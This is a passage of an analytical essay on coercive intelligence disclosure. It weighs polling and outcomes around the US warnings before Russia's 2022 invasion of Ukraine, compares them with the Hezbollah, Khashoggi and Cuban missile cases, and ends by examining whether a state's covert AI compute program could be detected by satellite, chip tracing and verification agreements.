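Polls show roughly how many people expected an attack, but not why. In an online YouGov (2022) poll of 4,428 American adults on 24 January, 47% expected Russia to invade Ukraine and 38% were unsure. In YouGov's poll of 1,500 adults for *The Economist* (2022), conducted between 12 and 15 February, 45% expected an invasion and 16% did not.

Between those polls, Washington had announced the video plot and warned that Russia could attack "any day now". The sampling error on the difference is about three percentage points either way, so any rise in expectations was probably small. The releases may still have kept expectations from falling. The share of Americans who called Russia an immediate and serious threat to the United States did rise, from 33% to 39%, in the week before the second poll.

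Question wording mattered at least as much as the date. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,321 American adults from 10 to 14 February, 55% thought the conflict would lead to war and 30% did not, Kim reports in *57% of Americans Say "No Troop Deployment Even if Russia Invades Ukraine"*. Both figures are higher than YouGov's because far fewer people gave no opinion.

The best source on European public opinion is *The crisis of European security* (2022), by the European Council on Foreign Relations. The think tank surveyed 5,529 people online in seven EU countries in the last ten days of January 2022. The share who thought an invasion likely that year was 73% in Poland, 64% in Romania, 55% in Sweden, 52% in Germany, 51% in both France and Italy, and 44% in Finland.

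The survey of the French and German publics concerned another invasion of any size. French and German officials also thought some sort of attack possible but doubted there would be an assault on Kyiv. The publics therefore may not have judged the danger better than their governments did, though the results seem to suggest it. The margin of error in both countries was three points, so even the majorities are uncertain.

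Expecting an invasion did not make people willing to accept the risks of stopping one. In Germany, France, Italy and Finland, more respondents opposed than supported defending Ukraine if it risked an economic downturn. Poland was the only country surveyed where most respondents accepted every risk that ECFR listed, including Russian military action.

Ukrainians had the most at stake and heard contradictory advice, since their own president was telling them to stay calm. Interfax-Ukraine's *Nearly half of Ukrainians perceive Russian military buildup on border* (2022) reports two polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS). Interfax's *Over 60% of Ukrainians do not believe in Russian invasion* (2022) reports results from the Gorshenin Institute. The table also includes Savanta's *Russians / Ukrainians Poll*, conducted for CNN, and Rating Group's *Dynamics of military threat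 assessment (February 16-17, 2022)* (2022).

| Pollster | Dates in 2022 | Ukrainians polled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIIS, via Interfax-Ukraine | 20–21 January | 1,205, by phone | 48.1% saw a real threat of invasion, 39.1% did not (December: 49.2% and 41.4%) |
| Gorshenin, via Interfax | 2–14 February | 2,000, face to face | 20.4% expected a large-scale invasion, 62.5% did not |
| Savanta | 7–15 February | 1,075, online | 21% thought a peaceful end to the tensions likely |
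| Rating Group | 16–17 February | 1,722, by phone | 19% rated the probability of a full-scale invasion high, 33% medium, 20% low; 25% saw no threat |

Few Ukrainians expected either peace or a full-scale invasion. Many probably expected the existing war to continue, since Russia had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014 and 73% of Savanta's Ukrainian respondents believed that Russian forces were already there. That would also explain why the Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *No to Russia's Aggression* (2022) found that only 14% of Ukrainians did not believe in a "new" invasion, down nine points from December.

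The share of respondents in Rating Group's "high" category fell from 28% to 19% within days. Interviewers made the later calls around the date American agencies had expected the attack, just after Moscow announced that some troops were going home. Some Ukrainians may have concluded that the danger had passed, though the poll cannot separate the effect of the Russian announcement from the effect of the date passing without an attack.

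None of these pollsters tested whether respondents had heard of a particular release, or what they would have believed without it. Satellite pictures and news of the troops reached the same people at the same time.

### Trust in the agencies

Two American polls give no sign that the accurate warnings built trust in the intelligence agencies. In *2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, Slick, Busby and Nguyen report YouGov polls for the University of Texas from May 2021 and May 2022, each with a final sample of 1,000 people. The share who said the agencies play a vital role fell from 60% to 56%. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the drop could be chance, but there was clearly no surge.

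About eight in ten respondents in both years thought the agencies were effective at learning the plans of hostile governments, the skill the warnings displayed, so opinion on that point already had little room to improve. Party loyalty mattered more, with 70% of Democrats but only 51% of Republicans calling the agencies vital in 2022. In 2020, under a Republican president, Republicans had been more supportive than Democrats.

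*Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) found little lasting change in public opinion. The share of respondents who said U.S. intelligence plays a "vital role" was 58% in 2023 and 62% in 2024.

AP-NORC (2022), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,289 adults from 18 to 21 February, just before the invasion. Only 23% had a great deal of confidence in the people who run the intelligence agencies, the same share as in September 2020. Another 52% had some confidence and 24% had hardly any, according to *Majority in U.S. oppose major role in Russia-Ukraine conflict* (Merchant and Fingerhut, 2022).

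Confidence in military leaders fell from 53% to 42% over the same period. The disclosures may have protected the intelligence agencies from a similar fall, but the poll doesn't support that explanation over others. Neither the Texas surveys nor AP-NORC's included a question about the Ukraine releases.

### The experiments

*The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports two experiments, one run on the day of the invasion and the other in February 2024. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw false Russian justifications for the war and fact-checks by American political figures, to separate the effects of these messages from those of other news. They then measured support for American responses. Some of the Russian claims reduced support for sanctions and military aid to Ukraine, and highly emotional falsehoods were especially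 likely to influence opinion.

This supports one assumption behind the 3 February release, that a gruesome staged video could have weakened the Western response, but it does not show that announcing the video in advance would have helped. Justwan and colleagues studied fact-checks of claims Russia had already made, whereas a prebuttal has to work before the audience has seen the lie. Even their earlier respondents answered after Russia had attacked, so the main American warning had already come true.

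The disclosures also used unnamed officials, a practice that *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. People were more supportive of their government's covert action when the message about it came from anonymous officials rather than named ones. The effect did not depend on party. People seem to have taken the anonymous message as a sign that the operation was succeeding.

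Lee would presumably find that result discouraging, since an anonymous statement is even harder to check than Price's. The result may also help explain the appeal of the December leak to *The Washington Post*. But the experiments measured support for a government's own secret use of force. People who hear an accusation against another country have to decide whether it is true, and an anonymous source might well make them less likely to believe it.

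No published experiment appears to have tested the prewar releases directly. A good test would have given one group Price's statement alone, another the statement with evidence they could check, and a third neither, then compared what they believed. Researchers could still run this test on a new accusation, but not on the Ukraine releases, because respondents now know that Russia invaded.

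## What the disclosures changed

Every claim about what the disclosures achieved depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Supporters credit them with delaying or disrupting the invasion, spoiling Russia's pretexts, speeding up the Western response and turning other countries against Moscow. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the campaign. Jones relies heavily on an oral history in which American officials recall their own decisions, and on newspaper reconstructions that quote many of the same people. These are good sources for what Washington did, but they can't establish why Moscow acted as it did. For example, Jones reports that Antony Blinken was convinced that public exposure had delayed the invasion, but his conviction doesn't establish that it did.

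### Deterrence and delay

The invasion went ahead, so the disclosures did not deter it, and they probably could not have. A government can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by convincing him that the attack will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, so the threatened punishment was mainly economic, and Jones thinks Putin expected Russia to withstand it. Denial required Ukraine to use the warnings to make itself harder to conquer, and its government mostly did not. According to American intelligence, Moscow thought it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The disclosures gave Putin little reason to change that estimate.

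Jones also cites the political scientist Bettina Renz, who argues that the West never had a strategy for deterring a full invasion and by late 2021 was engaged in "reactive crisis management". He concludes that people who blame the disclosures for failing to prevent the war expect too much of them. His conclusion is reasonable, though Ned Price said at the time that the disclosures were meant to "dissuade" Russia.

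In *The Limited Power of Public Disclosure*, Ofek Riemer (2022) treats the disclosures as a sign that the West would not fight. He argues that Western governments would have protected their best sources for use in the war if they had intended to defend Ukraine themselves. But Biden had already said that American troops would stay out, so Putin probably learned little from the disclosures that he did not already know.

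Some critics argue that publicity trapped Putin into attacking because he could no longer back down without losing face. Riemer finds this unconvincing. If Putin was bluffing to win concessions, the American warnings made his threat more believable, and he could have used that to bargain. If he had already decided to invade, embarrassment would not have stopped him, although exposure might have led him to attack sooner.

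Jones believes the disclosures delayed the attack. He relies on John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By moving through the loop faster, one side can keep forcing the other to rethink. Jones infers that the disclosures did this to the Kremlin, sowing distrust and "surely" making it change or abandon some plans. Boyd's theory gives a reason to expect a delay, but it is not evidence that one happened.

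If the disclosures delayed the invasion at all, the delay was short. American agencies had first expected an attack on about 16 or 17 February. They later found that Putin had ordered it for around 22 February, and it came on the 24th. If the first forecast was correct, the attack came about a week late. An American official had given reporters the date of 16 February, and Putin could easily have waited a few days to make Washington look foolish. But he may also have been waiting for his forces to be ready, or for the Beijing Olympics to end on 20 February, as Chinese officials had reportedly asked. The attack still fell within the period that *The Washington Post* had reported in December.

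The main plan also changed little. Russian forces came south from Belarus toward Kyiv and tried to seize Hostomel airport, as William Burns had told Volodymyr Zelensky they would. Burns's warning about Hostomel was private, so Russian planners may not have known that this part of the plan had leaked, but American officials had spoken publicly about an assault on the capital.

Exposure may also have made the Russians so suspicious of one another that they fought badly. Jones writes that American analysts were puzzled that field commanders had not received the war plan and that arriving troops did not know they were about to fight. Riemer suggests that the hunt for leaks may have damaged communication within the Russian government, and mentions reports that senior intelligence officers had been arrested. However, Putin had kept even his deputy chief of staff uninformed, and he had good reason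 to be angry with intelligence officers who had told him Ukraine would barely resist. Testing whether the disclosures made this secrecy worse would require Russian records from before and after December 2021.

### The pretexts that never appeared

According to Riemer, exposing Russia's plans for false pretexts and a puppet government apparently led Moscow to cancel or at least change them. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, is more cautious, saying the warnings "may have prevented" staged provocations, but only if Russia needed a provocation and meant it mainly for a Western audience.

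The warning about a puppet government can't show whether disclosure changed what Russia did, because Russia never captured Kyiv and so had nowhere to install one. The warning about a fake atrocity video is a better test. The video never appeared, but that is nearly as likely if exposure stopped it as if nobody had planned it, so any evidence that disclosure worked has to come from what Russia did instead.

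Russia did stage or invent other incidents. Jones lists false-flag operations in the last days before the invasion, including a car bombing in the Donbas that Russia blamed on Ukraine, and a false claim that Ukrainians were preparing some kind of radioactive event. On 18 February, separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk released videos announcing an emergency evacuation. Metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier.

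These incidents make the American warnings more credible because they show that Russia and its proxies were manufacturing pretexts of roughly the kind Washington had described. But they also weaken the claim that exposure stopped such operations, since Washington had been warning about false flags since 14 January and Russia still went ahead with several. Anyone who thinks exposure prevented the video has to explain why it did not prevent the car bombing. Perhaps a detailed warning can spoil one particular operation, while a general one does not discourage others. The video was the plot exposed in the most detail, which fits this explanation, but it is only one example.

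Moscow may also have decided that the video was unnecessary. Putin recognized the two separatist regions on 21 February, and their leaders then asked him for military help. When he announced the invasion, he accused Ukraine of genocide without a staged massacre as evidence. Price had presented the video as only one option, and Russia may have chosen another.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm, which makes it hard for an intelligence agency to build a reputation on the attacks it helps prevent. In 1961, for example, Britain sent troops to Kuwait after intelligence suggested that Iraq might invade. Iraq did not attack, and historians still disagree about whether it had intended to.

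The warnings seem more likely to have changed how people received the pretexts Russia did use. Huminski says they forced the Kremlin to keep inventing new stories, which took time and effort, and that these stories achieved little. He adds that this is "in the West's estimation". But independent investigators discredited the evacuation videos without secret intelligence, and the size of the invasion made it obvious who had attacked whom. A forged atrocity would probably have been more useful to Russia in a small operation like the seizure of Crimea, so prebuttals should matter most when an attack is small and deniable.

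### Sanctions and weapons

The effect on the Western coalition has the best evidence of the four, but it is easily confused with the effects of the invasion and of Ukraine's resistance. The order of decisions helps separate them.

| Date | Decision | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2021 | Doubtful NATO allies agree to start planning for an invasion | A month of confidential briefings |
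| January 2022 | Britain flies about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine | Further Russian build-up and public warnings |
| 22–23 February | Germany suspends approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline; the United States, Britain and the EU adopt limited sanctions | Putin recognizes the separatist regions |
| 24–25 February | Western governments impose heavier bank sanctions and restrict technology exports | Russia invades |
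| 26 February | Western governments agree to block Russia's central bank reserves and cut some banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system; Germany agrees to send weapons | Two days of Ukrainian resistance |

Early warning clearly gave officials time to prepare. Governments could hardly have coordinated the complicated bank sanctions and export controls of 24 and 25 February in a day without drafts. Jones says Washington had got several nations to agree on financial and trade restrictions just days before the invasion. If the attack had come as a surprise, the same measures would probably have taken weeks longer.

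But this mostly supports warning allies rather than the public. Jones puts the agreement to start planning about a month after the NATO briefings began in mid-November. The only major public release during that month was the *Washington Post* story of 3 December. The intensive public campaign began in January, when planning was already under way. Other early help needed no publicity, including the American cyber team's work in Kyiv and a secure line, approved in January, between Ukraine's armed forces and the American military headquarters in Germany.

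The harshest measures came only after the invasion. Germany refused to send weapons to Ukraine throughout almost three months of public warnings, then changed its policy on 26 February, two days into the war. By then it was clear that Kyiv would not fall at once, so the weapons would probably reach an army that could use them. The warnings may have shortened the argument in Berlin by making it harder to claim that Ukraine had provoked Russia, but they could not have shocked Germany as the attack did or shown that Ukraine would fight.

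Jones writes that NATO allies and the Ukraine Defense Contact Group increased military aid two days after the invasion, and counts this as a benefit of the warnings. The contact group, a coalition that coordinates arms for Ukraine, first met in late April, when the war itself had already given countries reasons to help, apart from the warnings.

Events in 2014 also suggest that a shock can change policy without a disclosure campaign. The EU's first sanctions over Crimea were weak. It imposed much tougher ones on Russian banks, energy and arms at the end of July, two weeks after a Russian missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. That was more than four months after Russia seized Crimea, whereas the comparable steps in 2022 came within days of the invasion. The 2022 invasion was far larger, which would have sped up the response anyway, but preparation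 probably accounts for some of the difference.

On the eve of the war, French and German assessments still rejected a full-scale attack on Kyiv. Huminski describes this skepticism himself, so he is too generous in calling the effort to convince allies and begin mobilizing them "decidedly successful". His judgment is fairer on mobilization, because the doubters had prepared for an attack they did not expect and were able to act quickly when it happened.

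### Governments outside the West

Amy Zegart argued that the disclosures made it harder for countries outside the alliance to side with Russia. Those countries' votes at the United Nations are a rough test of this because some came before the invasion.

On 31 January 2022, during the disclosure campaign, the Security Council voted on whether to hold a public meeting about the Russian build-up. Ten members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and India, Kenya and Gabon abstained. On 17 February Blinken told the council what the United States expected Russia to do, acknowledging that earlier American intelligence "ultimately did not bear out". On 25 February, the day after the invasion began, eleven members, now including Kenya and Gabon, voted for a resolution condemning the invasion, but Russia vetoed it. India and China abstained, as did the United Arab Emirates, which had voted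 for the January meeting. The two votes were on different questions, but they show no sign that the warnings had won over India or China.

In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, far more governments took a position:

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014: Crimea remains part of Ukraine | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| 2 March 2022: Russia must withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |
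| 7 April 2022: suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022: Russia's new annexations are invalid | 143 | 5 | 35 |

The 41 votes gained between 2014 and March 2022 could reflect the disclosures, but Russia had also gone from seizing a peninsula with few casualties to attacking a neighboring state's capital. The October vote suggests that the open violation mattered more. Support was almost the same as in March, though the vote concerned annexations that Putin had announced on television and that governments could understand without secret intelligence.

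Support was also much lower when governments had more to lose by acting. Only about 40 governments imposed sanctions, nearly all in Europe or allied with the United States. Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey voted in March for Russia to withdraw, but did not join the sanctions. Their votes suggest they rejected Russia's excuse for the invasion, or at least would not defend it. They kept trading with Russia to protect their own interests, which more evidence about Russian plans would not have changed.

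Without the disclosures, a few more governments might have abstained in March and blamed both sides, but nobody seems to have asked the diplomats who cast the votes. Huminski judges the campaign "markedly less successful" outside the West, and sees its failure with China and India as serious because of their ties to Moscow. He also notes that open-source confirmation counted for less there, since skeptics could dismiss groups such as Bellingcat as fronts for Western intelligence.

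### How coercive disclosure works

Riemer had studied this use of intelligence before the war. Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, describe how Israel, which had traditionally guarded its secrets closely, began publishing them to put pressure on its enemies. Both men are veterans of Israeli military intelligence. Their theory is that a published secret can work as a threat, in several ways:

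- **It reveals penetration.** The adversary learns that someone has been watching and may be able to strike what he has been hiding. Riemer and Sobelman call this an "informational threat". It needs no explicit ultimatum, especially from a state known for attacking first.
- **It uses up whatever it names.** A secret workshop is worth much less once its address is public. Riemer (2020), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, says disclosure "consumes" such sites, much as a bomb would.
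- **It brings in other people.** An adversary can ignore a private message. After a public one, he may have to answer to his own citizens, his allies and foreign governments.
- **It can continue.** The accuser can release information in stages and raise the price until the adversary changes course.

Riemer and Sobelman say that disclosure is often not enough by itself and works better alongside credible threats and military force. In a longer 2023 study, also called *Coercive Disclosure*, they add that it can fail or only partly succeed against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public pressure. In *Official Public Intelligence Disclosure as a Tool of Foreign Policy*, Riemer describes it as useful where open war has not yet broken out.

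The theory predicts roughly what happened in Ukraine. Putin was determined and could withstand criticism, and nobody was threatening to use force against him. The 2019 article came out before the war, so Riemer and Sobelman did not design that version to fit the result.

### Hezbollah's missile workshops

In 2017 Israel began a public campaign against a project to build precision-guided missiles in Lebanon for Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement. It opened with a speech by the head of Israeli military intelligence, who said that Israel could not "remain indifferent". Press reports of a possible Israeli strike then caused a brief war scare. That September the chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said that no precision weapons in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic sites. Riemer and Sobelman take this as a hint that the project had stalled or was not yet dangerous, but by early 2018 Israeli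 officials were worried about it again.

The best-known disclosure came in September 2018, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of Beirut marked with three sites where he said Hezbollah was converting rockets into guided missiles. A senior Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah evacuated the sites within days and had to find new ones. Four days after the speech, Lebanon's foreign minister took foreign ambassadors on a tour of the locations to show them that no missiles were there.

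The map disrupted the work but also gave Hezbollah time to remove the evidence. A hurried evacuation would explain why the ambassadors found nothing, but the claim that one took place comes from the service that ran the campaign. Israel had hoped that other governments would force Hezbollah and Iran to stop, but it had limited success, and Hezbollah continued the project.

Force was a weak threat in Lebanon because Hezbollah had promised to retaliate for any Israeli strike there, and Israel wanted to avoid a war. In Syria, Israel was already bombing Iranian and Hezbollah equipment, and it combined these air strikes with disclosures. In March 2019 it published photographs, surveillance footage and maps of a Hezbollah network near the Golan Heights. Riemer and Sobelman explain what Israel wanted from this release but do not report whether the network shut down.

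Using force after a disclosure can make later disclosures more threatening. In April 2019 the Israeli army published a photograph of Bahaa Abu al-Atta, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander in Gaza, and blamed him for rocket fire. Riemer reads this as a warning that Abu al-Atta could be killed if the attacks continued. Israel killed him that November. The warning had evidently not stopped him, but other commanders now had reason to take such a photograph seriously.

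Riemer also describes the reverse danger, that an adversary exposed repeatedly without further consequences may conclude that exposure is all it has to fear. It can then treat its project as being in an "immunity area", where the accuser will complain but not attack.

Israel had learned earlier that publicity is hard to control, when it campaigned in the early 1960s against German scientists who were helping Egypt build missiles. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, use the case to show that a campaign may achieve less than intended, have unplanned effects, or damage the state that runs it. Israel was accusing citizens of West Germany, which was secretly supplying it with arms. Mossad head Isser Harel resigned in 1963 after quarrelling with Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion over the affair.

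### Turkey and the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. Saudi Arabia first said he had left the building alive. Turkish officials then gave reporters a series of gruesome details, many apparently from recordings made inside the consulate. After more than two weeks, Saudi Arabia admitted that he was dead and blamed a fistfight. A few days later, its prosecutor said the killing had been planned.

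Alongside these leaks, Turkey shared material confidentially with other governments. On 10 November President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that officials from Saudi Arabia, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had listened to the recordings. A month later CNN published parts of a translated transcript, but Riemer and Sobelman note that its source was someone who had read the translation, not a Turkish official. Writing in 2023, they said that Turkey had never published the audio.

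The campaign established that Saudi agents had murdered Khashoggi, but it was much less successful in getting Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's effective ruler, punished. The CIA had reportedly concluded with high confidence that he ordered the killing. President Donald Trump played this down, asking "will anybody really know?", according to The Cipher Brief's *The Art of Sidelining Intelligence*. The United States sanctioned 17 Saudis but not the prince, who kept his power. In 2022 a Turkish court transferred its trial of the suspects to Saudi Arabia while Erdoğan was trying to repair relations.

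Without the leaks, Saudi Arabia would probably have kept to its first story for longer. But the American government had access to the recordings and its own intelligence assessment, and still chose to protect its relationship with the prince. Better evidence would not have changed that choice. Turkey's experience shows that a government may not act even after it is persuaded.

### Cuba in 1962

Supporters of disclosure often cite the Cuban missile crisis because the accused state backed down. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for a week while he decided what to do. On 22 October he revealed it on television, announced a naval blockade to stop further weapons shipments, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Riemer and Sobelman describe the revelation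 as a way to reinforce this ultimatum. On 25 October the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed enlarged photographs to the UN Security Council after his Soviet counterpart refused to say whether the missiles existed.

On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The pictures made Soviet denials useless and helped Kennedy justify the blockade to other countries, but Khrushchev could not have learned anything from them about his own missiles. Their effect on support from other countries was also limited, because the Organization of American States, a body of governments in the Americas, had endorsed the blockade on 23 October, two days before Stevenson's presentation.

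Several other things were pushing Khrushchev toward a deal. American warships were enforcing the blockade, troops were assembling for a possible invasion of Cuba, and American nuclear bombers were on high alert. Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev would get something in return for giving up his missiles.

The missiles were also easy to identify and possible to remove. Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, where American planes and sailors could count them. The count gave both governments a way to settle whether the Soviet Union had kept its promise to remove them.

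The CIA complained afterwards about the harm done by Kennedy's release of the U-2 photographs of Cuba, but the Soviet Union had known about the plane since shooting one down in 1960. Kennedy was preparing for war when he released the photographs, which complicates Riemer's view that disclosure signals an unwillingness to fight. That view seems safer when the accuser has already ruled out force, as Biden had.

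### Why Cuba turned out differently

| Case | What outsiders could examine | What the target had to give up | What stood behind the disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Photographs of the missiles | Missiles it could ship home | Blockade, threat of attack and concessions | Missiles removed |
| Hezbollah, 2018 | A map of three sites | Its missile project | A threat that risked war in Lebanon | Sites moved, project continued |
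| Khashoggi, 2018 | Leaked details; several governments heard recordings | A false story, then a powerful prince | Little beyond embarrassment | Story changed, prince unpunished |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Images of troops, little evidence about pretexts | A war its leader wanted | Sanctions, but no American troops | Invasion went ahead |

The Cuban case differed because the missiles themselves were the violation, whereas in 2022 Putin could keep his soldiers and tanks in place and deny that he would use them. Good images do not explain the difference, since they also let outsiders identify the Russian forces.

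How much the target must give up seems to matter more. Hezbollah could abandon three buildings and Saudi officials could change their story without losing what they cared about most. Disclosure alone may be enough to win concessions of this size. If disclosure did stop the fake atrocity video, that fits, because Russia could drop the video and still invade. Giving up the missile project or the war would have been a major defeat. Khrushchev accepted a loss that large when refusing risked nuclear war and agreeing got him something in return.

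These cases cannot show how much force is necessary, or whether the concessions to Khrushchev would have worked without it, because no other case had as much of either as Cuba did. Serbia's withdrawal from the Kosovo border in 2023 may be a smaller success of the same kind, but if Serbia never planned to invade, it gave up very little by pulling back.

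## Whether a covert AI program could be detected and shown to others

Photographs of a secret data center would be less conclusive than those of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and more like those of the Russian camps in 2021, because the same chips can train a dangerous new system or run an ordinary chatbot.

A government that accuses another of running a covert AI program has to show that the computing capacity exists, that someone is using it to build frontier AI, and that this breaks a commitment or threatens other countries. Research on verifying AI agreements deals mostly with detection, so judgments about how well each kind of evidence would persuade outsiders are largely inferences from that research and the Ukraine case.

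### What a frontier program needs

Frontier AI runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost $6.4 billion.

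Much of a site this large is visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can pick out in a sharp commercial image: long halls with flat, pale roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, Epoch's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300 megawatts.

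The chips also leave a commercial trail, because very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An investigator therefore has only a handful of suppliers to ask, though they would presumably be less help with chips that a country designs and sells at home, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger.

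Finally, a covert program would need researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the researchers important to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring, and some of the researchers might reveal the program. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and rewarding them as an American program does for people who report financial fraud, who receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. He still expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint.

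### How large a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, conclude that satellites can fairly reliably find a data center above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide it. Ten megawatts is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The figure depends on cooling. A site that size needs an array of cooling towers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of them stands out. A site with a tenth of that computing capacity has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's.

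Koopmanschap and Barten support the figure with a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program recognizes data centers in satellite images. It caught every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few, and a program that could spot half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

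The threshold may also be too optimistic for a search of a whole country. Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one among a million other buildings. If software wrongly flagged 1% of those buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, but much better for following construction at a known site. Epoch AI also usually starts from other clues. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts among the ways it discovers sites, and a covert program would try to stay out of all of them.

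Power records narrow the search only a little. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

Counting chips gives a rough ceiling on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's data have a known corporate owner. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about a tenth of that million if its chips were about as fast as an H100.

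Identifying a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located the facilities holding about 15% of the chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported covering an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary data centers that Epoch has not yet catalogued, so the gap is a poor measure of how much capacity anyone is hiding.

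Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing its work, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe their treatment of concealment as very uncertain. Their range is best read as a reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no such site exists.

### From a building to a violation

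Once someone knows where to look, good images can establish that a large data center exists, but its size will be uncertain, and the images won't show which chips are inside. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts. If analysts estimating its power from its cooling equipment were as unsure as Epoch was about Colossus, they would put it between 67 and 167 megawatts. Each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts at Horinger but about 0.85 at Colossus 2, the newer and larger xAI site. Analysts who did not know which chips the site used could therefore defend any figure from about 30,000 to nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents.

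Showing what the chips are doing is much harder. Epoch AI says the data centers it tracks may be used to experiment on AI models, train them or serve them to customers. Only some of that work would advance the frontier of AI, and all of it happens in similar buildings.

Measurements taken inside the building might not be conclusive either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to distinguish one kind of AI work from another by power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead the inspectors. They prefer compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun part of the work on a computer that both sides trust, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This requires the operator's cooperation, which an accuser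 would not have at a secret site.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six methods that could each eventually verify an agreement. Three use hardware in or near the chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They warn that other countries would find it harder to verify what an intelligence agency reports, which was the European allies' complaint in 2021.

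Whether the work is a violation depends on what the accused has promised. xAI's Colossus site is a small example. By April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15. Local residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. By October a satellite image showed 12, and xAI had approval for 15 permanent ones. Because the permit limited the number of turbines, which anyone could count from the air, the photographs proved the breach without anyone having to work out what xAI intended.

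An AI agreement could do something similar by requiring governments to declare their data centers. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so a large undeclared AI data center would be a violation even if it were not being used for anything dangerous. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate with verification a violation in itself.

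Without such an agreement, a state has no general duty to tell other governments about its data centers. The accuser then has to argue that the program threatens others, which requires knowing the program's purpose.

### Beijing Military City

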